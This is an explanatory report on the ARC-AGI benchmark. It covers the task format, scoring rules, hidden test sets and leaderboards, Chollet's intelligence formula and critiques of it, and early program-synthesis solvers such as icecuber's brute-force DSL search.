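# The ARC benchmark: what it is meant to measure and why program synthesis became a standard way to solve it

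## What does an ARC task look like, and how is it scored?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a series of AI tests made up mostly of small visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids paired with altered versions, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019 to test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge or practised skill. He later renamed the corpus ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence, because other AI benchmarks had similar names. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series, runs yearly competitions on it and publishes the scores of commercial AI models.

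For several years the best solvers were programs that searched for other programs. Today's systems solve most of the grid puzzles, and researchers disagree about whether they do so by general reasoning or by search and training fitted to the benchmark.

ARC has three versions. The original, ARC-AGI-1, is a 2019 collection of 1,000 grid puzzles, most of which people can solve without practice. It remained difficult for AI systems until December 2024, when OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview scored 75%, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

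ARC-AGI-2, released on 24 March 2025, uses the same puzzle format, and its puzzles often combine several rules. Human participants in its testing took an average of 2.7 minutes per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*).

ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026 and replaces the still grids with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The benchmark scores a player by how many actions the player takes compared with people (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*), so a percentage on this version means something different from one on the other two.

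### The format

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs. A single hidden rule links every input in the task to its output, and the solver must supply the outputs for the test inputs.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a grid as any rectangle from 1x1 to 30x30 cells, with each cell holding one of ten colours. In the original collection, the median grid was 9 cells high and 10 wide, and tasks had an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs and usually one test input, occasionally two or three. The files store grids as lists of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* notes that the match between numbers and colours is arbitrary. A person normally sees coloured squares, while a language model normally receives rows of digits.

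The rules vary widely. In Chollet's examples, the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray cells from a picture, extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, or find the shape that appears most often. None of these requires language or facts about the world. Chollet tried to restrict the tasks to what he called Core Knowledge priors, the basic notions of objects, number, geometry and goals that young children already have. He also meant every task to be unique, so that solving one would give little direct help with the next.

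The solver must choose the output grid's height and width and the colour of every cell. ARC tasks don't offer a list of possible answers, as many similar-looking IQ tests do.

### A small invented task

The task below is a made-up example, much easier than most real ARC tasks. The number 0 stands for the background.

```
                  input       output

demonstration 1   0 0 0       0 0 0
                  2 0 0       2 2 2
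                  0 0 0       0 0 0

demonstration 2   0 2 0       2 2 2
                  0 0 0       0 0 0
                  0 0 0       0 0 0

demonstration 3   0 0 0       0 0 0
                  0 0 0       0 0 0
                  0 0 2       2 2 2

test              0 0 0         ?
                  0 0 5
                  0 0 0
```

In each demonstration, one input cell has colour 2, and the output fills that cell's row with 2. The test input has one cell of colour 5. The intended rule is "fill the non-zero cell's row with its colour", so the correct answer has 5 5 5 in the middle row and zeros elsewhere.

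However, other rules fit all three demonstrations just as well. "Fill the row with colour 2" would produce 2 2 2 in the middle row of the test output, while a rule triggered only by cells of colour 2 would leave the test grid unchanged. Real tasks usually have demonstrations varied enough to exclude such rules, but a few examples can never exclude every alternative, so a solver needs some sense of which rules are natural.

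### What counts as a correct answer

An answer is correct only if the output grid has the right size and the right colour in every cell. There is no partial credit. Guessing is hopeless because even a solver that knew the output was 3x3 would have a billion possible grids to choose from.

The invented task shows why the scoring is so strict. Some teams track their own progress by the share of correct cells, which ARC Prize's guide calls pixel correctness. If that were the score, the answer with 2 2 2 in the middle row would get six cells of nine, while a solver that understood nothing and copied the test input would get seven.

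Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, which he thought was enough to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and people's mistakes in filling in a grid. After each attempt, the solver would learn only whether the answer was right or wrong. The limit has since dropped to two for both people and machines, and ARC Prize (2025) applied it to its human testers when it launched ARC-AGI-2. With two attempts at the invented task, a solver could submit both the row of 5s and the row of 2s and be marked correct without deciding which rule was right.

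The scoring of tasks with several test inputs has also changed. In 2019 such a task counted as solved only if the solver got all of them right. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, an entrant submits exactly two grids for every test input, and the final score is an average over the test outputs, so solving one of a task's two test inputs earns partial credit. About a third of the tasks that Chollet and colleagues tried out on people for ARC-AGI-2 had more than one test input.

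### Induction, transduction and program synthesis

There are two broad ways to get from the demonstration pairs to an answer.

Induction means finding an explicit rule and then applying it. For the invented task, an inductive solver would find a rule like "find the cell that is not 0, then paint its whole row in that cell's colour". The solver would check that the rule turns all three demonstration inputs into the correct outputs before applying it to the test input.

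Transduction means predicting the test output directly, without writing down a rule. A neural network might take in the three demonstration pairs and the test input as one string of digits and output nine more digits: three zeros, three 5s, three zeros. Even if the network contains something like a rule, the rule isn't written out, so nobody can check it by running it on the demonstration inputs.

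Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification. In ARC, the specification is that the program must turn each demonstration input into its output. Program synthesis is the most common form of induction on ARC because a rule written as a program has an unambiguous effect on a given grid. Inferring a rule in plain English would also count as induction, but someone or something would have to interpret the rule.

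The main practical advantage of induction is that a program can be checked against the demonstration pairs, but a wrong program can still pass. In the invented task, a program that paints the row with colour 2 passes the check on all three pairs and then fails on the test. A program that reproduces every demonstration pair but gives the wrong test output is called a spurious program.

ARC scoring compares only the solver's finished grid with the correct one, so a correct answer earns the same credit however the solver reached it.

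### Public and hidden tasks

Chollet divided the 1,000 tasks of ARC-AGI-1 into 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 hidden tasks. The training tasks are easier and introduce the format and basic concepts. ARC Prize now lists the hidden tasks as two sets of 100. The private evaluation set has determined competition results since 2020. The semi-private set dates from mid-2024 and is for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so testing them requires sending the tasks to those companies. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data but acknowledges that some could still leak, which is why the set is called "semi-private".

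| Version | Training (public) | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Official scores come from the hidden tasks because Chollet set out to test what he called developer-aware generalization, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen. A programmer who can see the tasks can solve them personally and write the solutions into the system, so the score measures the programmer's ability rather than the system's. A language model may also be trained on the answers without anyone intending it, since the public tasks and their answers are on the web, where companies gather training text.

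A system can score much higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones. In 2024, ARC Prize ran several systems on both sets for *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The program that had won the 2020 competition, by an entrant known as icecuber, solved 39% of the public tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write Python programs, and his method scored about the same on both sets, at 42% and 43%.

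ARC Prize could not say exactly why the scores differed, but it listed small samples, contaminated training data, solutions overfitted to the public examples, and easier public tasks as possible causes. Contaminated training data cannot explain icecuber's drop, since that program searched over hand-written operations and had not learned from the web. Harder hidden tasks probably explain part of it, though Greenblatt's score should then have fallen too. The 2020 winner's public score was more than twice its score on unseen tasks.

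Hidden tasks also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the competitions from 2020 to 2024 disclosed some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and each score gave entrants a small hint about what worked on them. The sets are also small. In a set of 100 tasks, each task is worth one percentage point, so a gap of two or three points between systems may reflect only a couple of tasks.

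### Two kinds of leaderboard

The yearly competition runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants submit their code, and Kaggle runs it on fixed hardware with a time limit and no internet connection. The hidden tasks therefore never leave Kaggle's machines, and entrants cannot use commercial models such as GPT or Claude, though they can use models that anyone can download. To win a prize, entrants must also publish their code.

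ARC Prize set the limit on computing power because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence and did not want to reward brute force. It argued in 2024 that, with unlimited computing power, one could solve ARC by trying every combination of operations in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of problem, in this case transforming grids.

Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that the 2026 allowance was four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2, and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. To fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto such hardware, Frieder removed some of its components and stored others at three bits per number. The resulting system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 "public leaderboard", Kaggle's live standings, which are based on the semi-private tasks despite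 the name. The private tasks decide the final ranking. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target in that ranking in December 2026, the best with 91.25%.

Commercial models appear on a separate list, the Verified Leaderboard, for which ARC Prize itself tests the models on the semi-private tasks. The models can be any size and run on their makers' machines. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives the task and returns a grid. By default it has no tools, so it can reason at length but cannot run a program to check its idea. ARC Prize reports the result of a single run rather than an average. It tests commercial services only from companies that take in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a firm with that many customers has good reason to build models that do more than solve puzzles.

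The two lists also differ greatly in what a solver may spend. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning Kaggle entry of 2025 used about $0.20 of computing per task. The stated limit on the Verified Leaderboard is $10,000 per run, or about $83 for each of the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. At least one run has exceeded that limit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) puts the cost of that model's run on the games at $26,000. For this reason the Verified Leaderboard plots every score against its cost per task.

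## What is ARC meant to measure?

ARC Prize plots scores against cost because of an argument Chollet made in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. He held that we can learn little about a system's intelligence from a high score until we know how much knowledge and practice went into that score. Most of the paper is about how to define and measure intelligence, and the last part presents ARC as a first attempt at a test that fits the definition.

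### Why skill is not enough

For decades, AI researchers measured progress by picking a task that seemed to require intelligence and building a system that did it well. Chess was the best-known case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess, and its builders had learned little about intelligence in general.

Chess skill is reasonable evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing the game, and people have limited time to practice, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it. Chollet argued that the same inference fails for a machine, because programmers can write their own understanding of the game into the system or train it on far more games than any person could play. Both methods can increase the system's skill without making it any better at learning.

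In principle, a program could play a game such as chess well using data alone. It could store good moves for a huge number of positions and, when given a new position, look up the most similar one. Storing more positions would make it play better, but it would not get better at handling positions unlike the stored ones, and it could not play draughts.

Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how far it had to generalize. He specified a range of tasks because he did not believe that any intelligence works equally well on every conceivable problem. He was interested in the range that people can handle.

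### The formula

Chollet also wrote the definition as a long equation. Without its weights and subscripts, it comes to this:

```
                              skill x generalization difficulty
intelligence  =  average of  -----------------------------------
                 over tasks         priors + experience
```

Skill is how well the system ends up performing a task.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that training does not provide. Chollet compared the shortest program that performs well in the test with the shortest one that performs best in training. The difficulty is close to 0 if the training program also works in the test, and close to 1 if most of the test program would still have to be written from scratch.

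Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before any training. Experience is the amount of useful new information that the system received during training, so data that is irrelevant or repeats what the system already knows doesn't count.

Suppose two systems learn the same task and both reach a skill of 1. System A started with little relevant knowledge, while System B's developers built much of the solution into it.

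| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| System B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.375 |

System A scores 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and System B scores 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. System A therefore did more than five times as well on Chollet's measure, although an ordinary leaderboard would show the two systems tied.

The same task is less difficult for System B because it had less left to work out. Chollet's full definition of difficulty subtracts both what the system already contained and what training reveals about the solution. Built-in knowledge therefore counts against a system twice, by lowering the difficulty in the numerator and increasing the denominator.

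Chollet penalizes built-in knowledge because he wants to measure developer-aware generalization. If a programmer has seen puzzles about rotation and adds a "rotate" command, the system's success on its first rotation puzzle depends a lot on what the programmer already knew.

Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information. He noted that one could also measure it by time, energy or computing power, but he chose not to include these.

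### Objections to the formula

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so the values in the table are only illustrations. All the terms except skill depend on algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No procedure can find that length in every case. A file compressor gives an upper limit, but a shorter program might still exist. The logician Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

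He also raises the less familiar problem that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Theorists usually ignore the difference because it is bounded, but the bound can be arbitrarily large, and the difference does not cancel out in a ratio.

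Generalization difficulty is the length of the part of the solution that training leaves open, divided by the length of the whole solution. Gurevich gives an example in which these lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. He then switches to a language that adds a million to every length. The lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty rises to almost exactly 1. The task's rating has gone from nearly trivial to almost as hard as possible, although neither the task nor the system has changed.

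One reply is to choose a sensible language and use it consistently. Gurevich accepts this in principle, though it does not make the quantities computable. He also doubts that the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach, since Chollet proves no theorems with it and could treat it as inspiration. Chollet's argument that a system can gain skill from built-in knowledge or extra training data, without becoming more intelligent, needs no equation. But without usable numbers, nobody can claim to have measured a system's intelligence in Chollet's sense, with ARC or any other test.

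The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who won the 2010 Turing Award, raised a different objection when Gurevich asked for his opinion. He granted that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. People use "intelligence" to mean many different things, including whatever IQ tests measure, and Valiant thought it hard to argue that any model fits that usage well. Gurevich also doubts that intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough to make a test of that efficiency worth having.

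### How the definition shaped the puzzles

Chollet could not compute his formula, but he could design a test on which skill would be harder to buy.

Chollet gave each task only a few demonstration pairs, so that every solver would get the same small amount of experience with the hidden rule. He also limited how far developers could prepare a system in advance by making each task unique, keeping some sets of tasks hidden, and writing the tasks by hand. If a program had generated them, developers could have worked out how it operated and produced unlimited practice material.

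He also spelled out the Core Knowledge priors, which he based on the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. They fall into four groups:

- **Objects:** Cells that touch or share a colour can form one thing, which remains the same thing when noise or another shape partly covers it. Objects can also affect each other by contact, as when a shape slides until it hits a wall.
- **Goals:** The grids do not move, but a solver can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles to a target.
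- **Numbers:** Some tasks require counting, comparing or sorting, almost always with quantities below about ten.
- **Geometry:** This group includes lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the list leaves out language because written English would disadvantage both people who don't know the language and AI systems without extensive training on text.

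An ARC score is the share of test outputs that the solver got right, which corresponds roughly to the skill term in the formula. Even with these precautions, the score is not a value of the formula, because it doesn't measure priors or experience. The demonstration pairs limit what a solver can learn about a task during the test, but nothing limits what a developer teaches the system beforehand. A person who has never seen a grid puzzle and a model trained on millions of them would get the same credit for the same answer.

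Two systems with the same score can therefore be very different. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, compared the costs of systems with similar accuracy and found that their efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. ARC Prize's cost-per-task figures show such differences, but they cover the cost of running a system on the puzzles. They give little indication of how much the system had learned beforehand, which Chollet's denominator is meant to account for.

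### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Chollet described ARC as a test of fluid intelligence, which people mainly rely on when they work out the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence of shapes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished it from crystallized intelligence, which consists of the knowledge and methods a person has picked up through education and experience. A vocabulary test relies mainly on crystallized intelligence.

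The terms "general intelligence" and "fluid intelligence" both come from statistics on test results. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. They infer a related factor, fluid intelligence, from tests of reasoning about new problems.

The best-known test of this kind is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each question shows an arrangement of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from several options. ARC looks similar, since both tests use abstract shapes instead of language and require the test-taker to find a hidden rule.

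Chollet thought existing IQ tests were unsuitable for machines because they assume that the test-taker has not prepared for that exact type of question. A developer who knows the test will use Raven's matrices can write a program just for those. Like Deep Blue, it would be good at one task without being generally intelligent. ARC's variety of tasks was meant to prevent this.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) points out that ARC's likeness to Raven's does not show that it measures the same ability. Two tests can look alike and still depend on different abilities, such as visual search or working memory. An ARC solver has to build the answer instead of recognizing it, search through more possibilities, and get used to the conventions of a world of coloured cells. These differences could strengthen or weaken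 the link with fluid intelligence. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people who do well on ARC also do well on established tests, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of no such evidence.

Even if ARC scores correlated strongly with Raven's scores, ARC would measure only part of fluid intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human abilities, divides fluid intelligence into deductive reasoning, which psychologists test largely with words; reasoning about quantities; and inductive reasoning, which they often test with figures. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that ARC involves only inductive reasoning. They add that the abstraction in ARC stays close to what is visible. A solver may notice that two shapes are mirror images, but no grid puzzle requires recognizing that a clock, a thermometer and a yardstick are all measuring instruments. Science and mathematics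 depend heavily on concepts of the second kind, which people normally handle through language.

ARC Prize's case for excluding language makes sense for a test that should suit any conceivable machine. It is less convincing for the leaderboard, where most entries are language models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also dispute the idea that language is just acquired knowledge. They argue that individual languages are cultural products, but the ability to use language is a normal part of the human mind. They think a test without language can still measure some reasoning, but can't represent reasoning as a whole.

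### Weaknesses that Chollet conceded

Chollet acknowledged in the 2019 paper that nobody had established ARC's validity, one of several weaknesses he listed. Psychologists call a test valid if its results predict how people do at other things. Chollet proposed a large study of human test-takers, and later a check on whether systems that score well on ARC are also useful outside it.

He also admitted that ARC does not quantify generalization. The evaluation tasks differ from the training tasks, but nobody had measured by how much. This is a serious gap, because generalization difficulty is half of the formula's numerator. The meaning of an 80% score depends on how similar the tasks are to the public ones, and the score alone doesn't show that.

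His third concern was the collection's size. A thousand tasks written by one person may reuse the same ideas, which could let a system succeed by an unintelligent shortcut. He hoped public competitions would expose such shortcuts.

The pass-or-fail format also bothered him, because people often solve everyday problems by trial and error. He suggested a version in which the solver could ask for new examples and receive feedback, with a score that depends on how many examples it needs. That would bring the experience term into the measurement. ARC-AGI-3 partly does this by counting a player's actions.

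Finally, he was unsure about the priors, because psychologists may have the wrong list of innate knowledge and the puzzles may not match it. Some of this uncertainty is again about language. Spelke and others who defend Core Knowledge tend to see language as a powerful addition to older mental systems, while many cognitive scientists think it reorganizes thinking altogether. If the second group is right, an adult solving a grid puzzle may be using much more than infants have.

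### From people to machines

Even if a study showed that people need fluid intelligence to do well on ARC, it would not follow that a machine with a high score has it. Chollet himself argues that people need general abilities to become good at chess, but Deep Blue became good at it without them. ARC is a better test than chess only to the extent that its design prevents machines from doing well without such abilities.

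Chollet expected that a machine able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of practical tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this speculative and noted that the AI pioneer Allen Newell had hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to progress on broad cognitive abilities. He wrote that ARC could disappoint in the same way if it turned out to have unforeseen shortcuts.

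Other researchers more readily assumed that ARC measures the same ability in machines as in people. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) treats ARC as suitable for assessing fluid intelligence because it resists memorization and is very difficult for language models. Resistance to memorization gives this view some support, but difficulty gives it little, because a test can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

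Perception is one such reason. People see at once which cells belong together, while a language model may misread the shapes before it starts looking for a rule. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who examined models' mistakes on ARC tasks by hand and attributed about 80% of them to perception. Results improved significantly when Wang and colleagues had a stronger vision model describe the grids in words and left the reasoning model unchanged. Early low scores may therefore have made models look worse at reasoning than they were. This objection doesn't apply to high scores, though, and models now solve most of the grid puzzles.

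The objection about priors applies to high scores as well. Chollet recommended comparing the intelligence of two systems only if their priors are similar enough. People and language models don't meet that condition, because models lack much of the physical and spatial understanding that people have from early childhood but have absorbed vast amounts of text and code. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that many successful ARC systems turn the puzzles into Python programs, which lets them use what their models learned about Python. By Chollet's rule, nobody should treat a chart that puts people and models on the same scale as a comparison of their intelligence.

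ARC Prize's main reply is based on past scores. If stored knowledge were enough, scores would have risen steadily as language models grew, but for years they barely rose. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. Scores jumped when companies built models that work through a problem at length before answering. The foundation says that these were the first language models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", and that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint their arrival. It adds that the same kind of model later made AI coding tools successful.

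This is evidence that ARC scores depend on something other than the amount of stored knowledge. It is limited evidence that ARC measures what it is meant to measure, because it comes from a single episode, and the models that improved on ARC differed from their predecessors in several ways at once, including their training.

Fluid intelligence is supposed to be the ability to reason without relying on knowledge of the field, which also fits awkwardly with the foundation's own account of these models. The foundation says that they reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where their training could check answers automatically, whereas human reasoning does not depend on these conditions. It also believes that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles has reduced the need for models to adapt to new ones in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If so, a high score on those versions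 can partly reflect crystallized skill at ARC puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) points out that high accuracy does not show whether a model uses the abstractions that the puzzles were designed to test.

### How ARC Prize now words its claim

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as having measured "passive fluid intelligence". The word "passive" separates them from the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

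The ARC Prize Foundation makes a much bolder claim for the series as a whole, calling it the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. It defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, because developers could produce that kind of skill with enough data.

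The word "only" is hard to defend even if one accepts the foundation's definition, because Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed ProofGrid to test fluid intelligence too, using proofs in symbolic logic. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several ways of defining AGI and makes a broader criticism. Definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass easily, while Chollet's approach risks tying general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzles that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. The interactive games have since widened the class, but they are still abstract worlds of coloured cells.

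In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives the series the more modest purpose of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and it expects to need new versions as AI improves. A low machine score on a new version therefore partly results from how the designers chose the tasks. It shows that machines still trail people on some tasks, but not how far they trail across the whole range of tasks in Chollet's definition.

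## Why was ARC treated as a program synthesis problem from the start?

In the 2019 paper, Chollet advised anyone trying to solve ARC to think of it as a program synthesis benchmark, and most early entrants did. He predicted that program synthesis would win the first public competition, held in 2020, and all the winning entries used it, according to Knoop and Chollet's *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024).

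### A puzzle that is already a specification

In programming by example, a branch of program synthesis, the user supplies a few inputs and their expected outputs, and the software looks for a program that fits them. Its best-known success is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. If a column holds full names and the user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", Excel can fill in the rest of the new column. FlashFill has its own small language for manipulating text. Ferré (2025) explains in *MADIL* that it computes the set of all programs in that language that fit the examples.

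An ARC task has the same form, but with grids instead of text, so a program search can start without first converting the puzzle into another format.

A computer can also check a candidate program exactly and with little computation, which is not possible for many older visual puzzles. In the Bongard problems of 1967, for example, the solver must describe what distinguishes two groups of pictures, and a person must judge whether the description is right.

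The check is fairly demanding because one program must reproduce every pair. In the invented task from the beginning of this report, "fill the middle row with 2s" works for the first demonstration but fails on the other two. A program that passes also works on grids of any size, since "fill the row" means the same thing in a grid 3 cells wide as in one 30 cells wide.

Searching for programs also cuts down the number of possible answers. A 30x30 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways, as Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) note in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*. A program search considers only the grids that some reasonably short program would produce from the test input.

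Program synthesis does not fit ARC perfectly. In some tasks, the solver has to copy a pattern that appears only in the demonstration outputs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's solver could not do these tasks because its programs took one input grid at a time and had no access to the other pairs.

### Why neural networks scored near zero

Neural networks dominated AI research in 2019, but Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. A network learns by adjusting its parameters slightly over a very large number of examples, but an ARC task has only three or four. Training on other tasks didn't make up for this, since there were only 400 training tasks and each evaluation task had a new rule.

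Knoop and Chollet describe machine learning and program synthesis as having opposite weaknesses. Machine learning needs examples that densely cover the problem. Program synthesis can work from very few examples, but the number of programs it has to consider grows very rapidly as the programs get longer.

Exact scoring also put neural networks at a disadvantage, because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A network that predicts each cell correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get an entire 9x10 grid right only about 1% of the time. A correct program avoids this problem because it makes no random errors.

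Knoop and Chollet report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0%. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee later gave two of its smaller versions three attempts at each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. One solved none and the other solved two. They also describe Golubev, a 2020 competition entrant who had some success with machine learning by keeping the problem narrow. Golubev trained a separate decision tree for each task to predict where to crop the grid, and solved 7% of the private tasks.

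### Chollet's sketch of a solver

Chollet outlined how a program synthesis solver might work:

1. Build a DSL that can express the solution to any ARC task, with the Core Knowledge priors as its basic operations.
2. For each new task, generate programs in this language that turn every demonstration input into its output, reusing parts of programs that worked on earlier tasks.
3. Rank these programs by how simple they are, or by how likely they seem given the solutions to the training tasks.
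4. Run the best three on the test input and submit the results, three being the number of attempts then allowed.

Chollet expected the language to be difficult to build, because the set of possible ARC tasks deliberately has no formal definition. A developer can therefore never be sure that a language covers all of them.

He also warned that the simplest program that fits the demonstrations may not work on the test input. In the invented task, the spurious rule "fill the row with colour 2" is if anything simpler than the intended one, because it doesn't look up the cell's colour.

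### Designing the language

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee give a miniature example of a DSL with just two operations. One takes a grid and returns its most common colour, ignoring the black background. The other takes a grid and a colour and erases everything that isn't that colour. Together they make a program:

```
keep_only(grid, most_common_colour(grid))
```

The program removes every colour except the most common one. The language also has types, which rule out errors such as passing a grid to an operation that needs a colour. Without them, a search would waste much of its time on programs that can't run.

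A language with too few operations, or overly specialised ones, cannot express the solutions to many tasks. If the operations are very basic, the language can express nearly everything, but the programs become too long to find. Python, an extreme case, can express the solution to any ARC task, but a search that tried random Python programs would almost never reach the right one. It would also turn up many spurious programs, such as ones that store the demonstration outputs.

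Michael Hodel, who won the ARCathon 2022 competition with brute-force search, wrote the best-known language for ARC. He wanted it to be expressive enough for any ARC task while having few operations, each useful for many tasks, according to the documentation of an adapted version, *arc-dsl-llm* (mdda, 2024). *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) counts 160 functions in the language. Some find or recolour objects, some rotate or fill grids, some measure distances, and others combine functions into new ones.

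Hodel also wrote a solution by hand for each of the 400 training tasks. Andrews (2024), in *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge*, discusses one for a task in which the solver must fill enclosed areas with colour 4. In plain words, Hodel's program does this:

```
regions  = all connected areas of a single colour
black    = the regions that have colour 0
enclosed = the black regions that do not touch the edge of the grid
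output   = the input with the enclosed regions painted colour 4
```

A person would probably say "fill in the insides". The language has no operation for "inside", so the program instead fills black regions that don't touch the edge. That works on this task, but it would fail on a grid where something other than a closed outline cut off an open black area from the edge.

The 400 solutions show that the language can express many ARC rules, but not that a computer can find those programs, since Hodel wrote them after looking at the tasks.

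Developers still find it hard to design such a language. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes two hand-designed prototypes, one based on whole grids and single cells and the other on objects and their relations, but neither could express enough of the training tasks. The developers then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list the main concepts in all 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and used Anthropic's Claude Code to help build a language around the most common ones. This language has 91 functions, about half of them for objects and relations.

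*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) points out that each function added to a system gives it more prior knowledge, which makes it less intelligent by Chollet's measure even if its score goes up.

### How the 2020 winner worked

Johan Sokrates Wind, known as icecuber, won the 2020 competition with a program that used no machine learning. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe it as a DSL of 42 grid functions combined with a very fast brute-force search in C++. Some functions come in several versions, such as one for erasing each of the ten colours, so there are 142 in all. Each takes one grid and returns one grid. Typical functions crop a grid, recolour it or fill the inside of its objects.

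The search applies a function to all the demonstration inputs and the test input at once, which produces a set of grids that Wind called a piece. It then applies every function to that piece to produce more pieces, and continues until it has tried chains of up to four functions.

Many chains lead to the same result. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original. The program stores each distinct piece only once and does not explore duplicates further, but it can still store up to 10 million pieces for a single task.

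The program then compares the pieces with the demonstration outputs. If a piece matches all of them, the program has found a candidate solution. It already has the answer for the test input, because the search transformed that grid along with the demonstration inputs.

Often no single piece matches the output, so Wind's program tries to build it by stacking pieces, treating the background as transparent. Suppose a task requires drawing a blue border around a red shape. One chain of functions might produce only the border, while the original input supplies the shape, so stacking the two gives the right answer. The program builds these stacks greedily, each time choosing the piece that best matches the cells not yet accounted for. It then ranks its solutions by a measure of complexity and submits the top three.

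Ferré thinks the stacking was a key reason for Wind's success. It let the program combine grids without functions that take two grids, which would have made the search grow much faster.

The program solved 20.6% of the private tasks. Most other solvers that searched a DSL scored under 10%, according to Ferré.

Wind's score was much higher on the public evaluation tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest this is partly because he had developed the language by solving 100 of the harder tasks by hand, so it suited those tasks particularly well.

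### The combinatorial explosion

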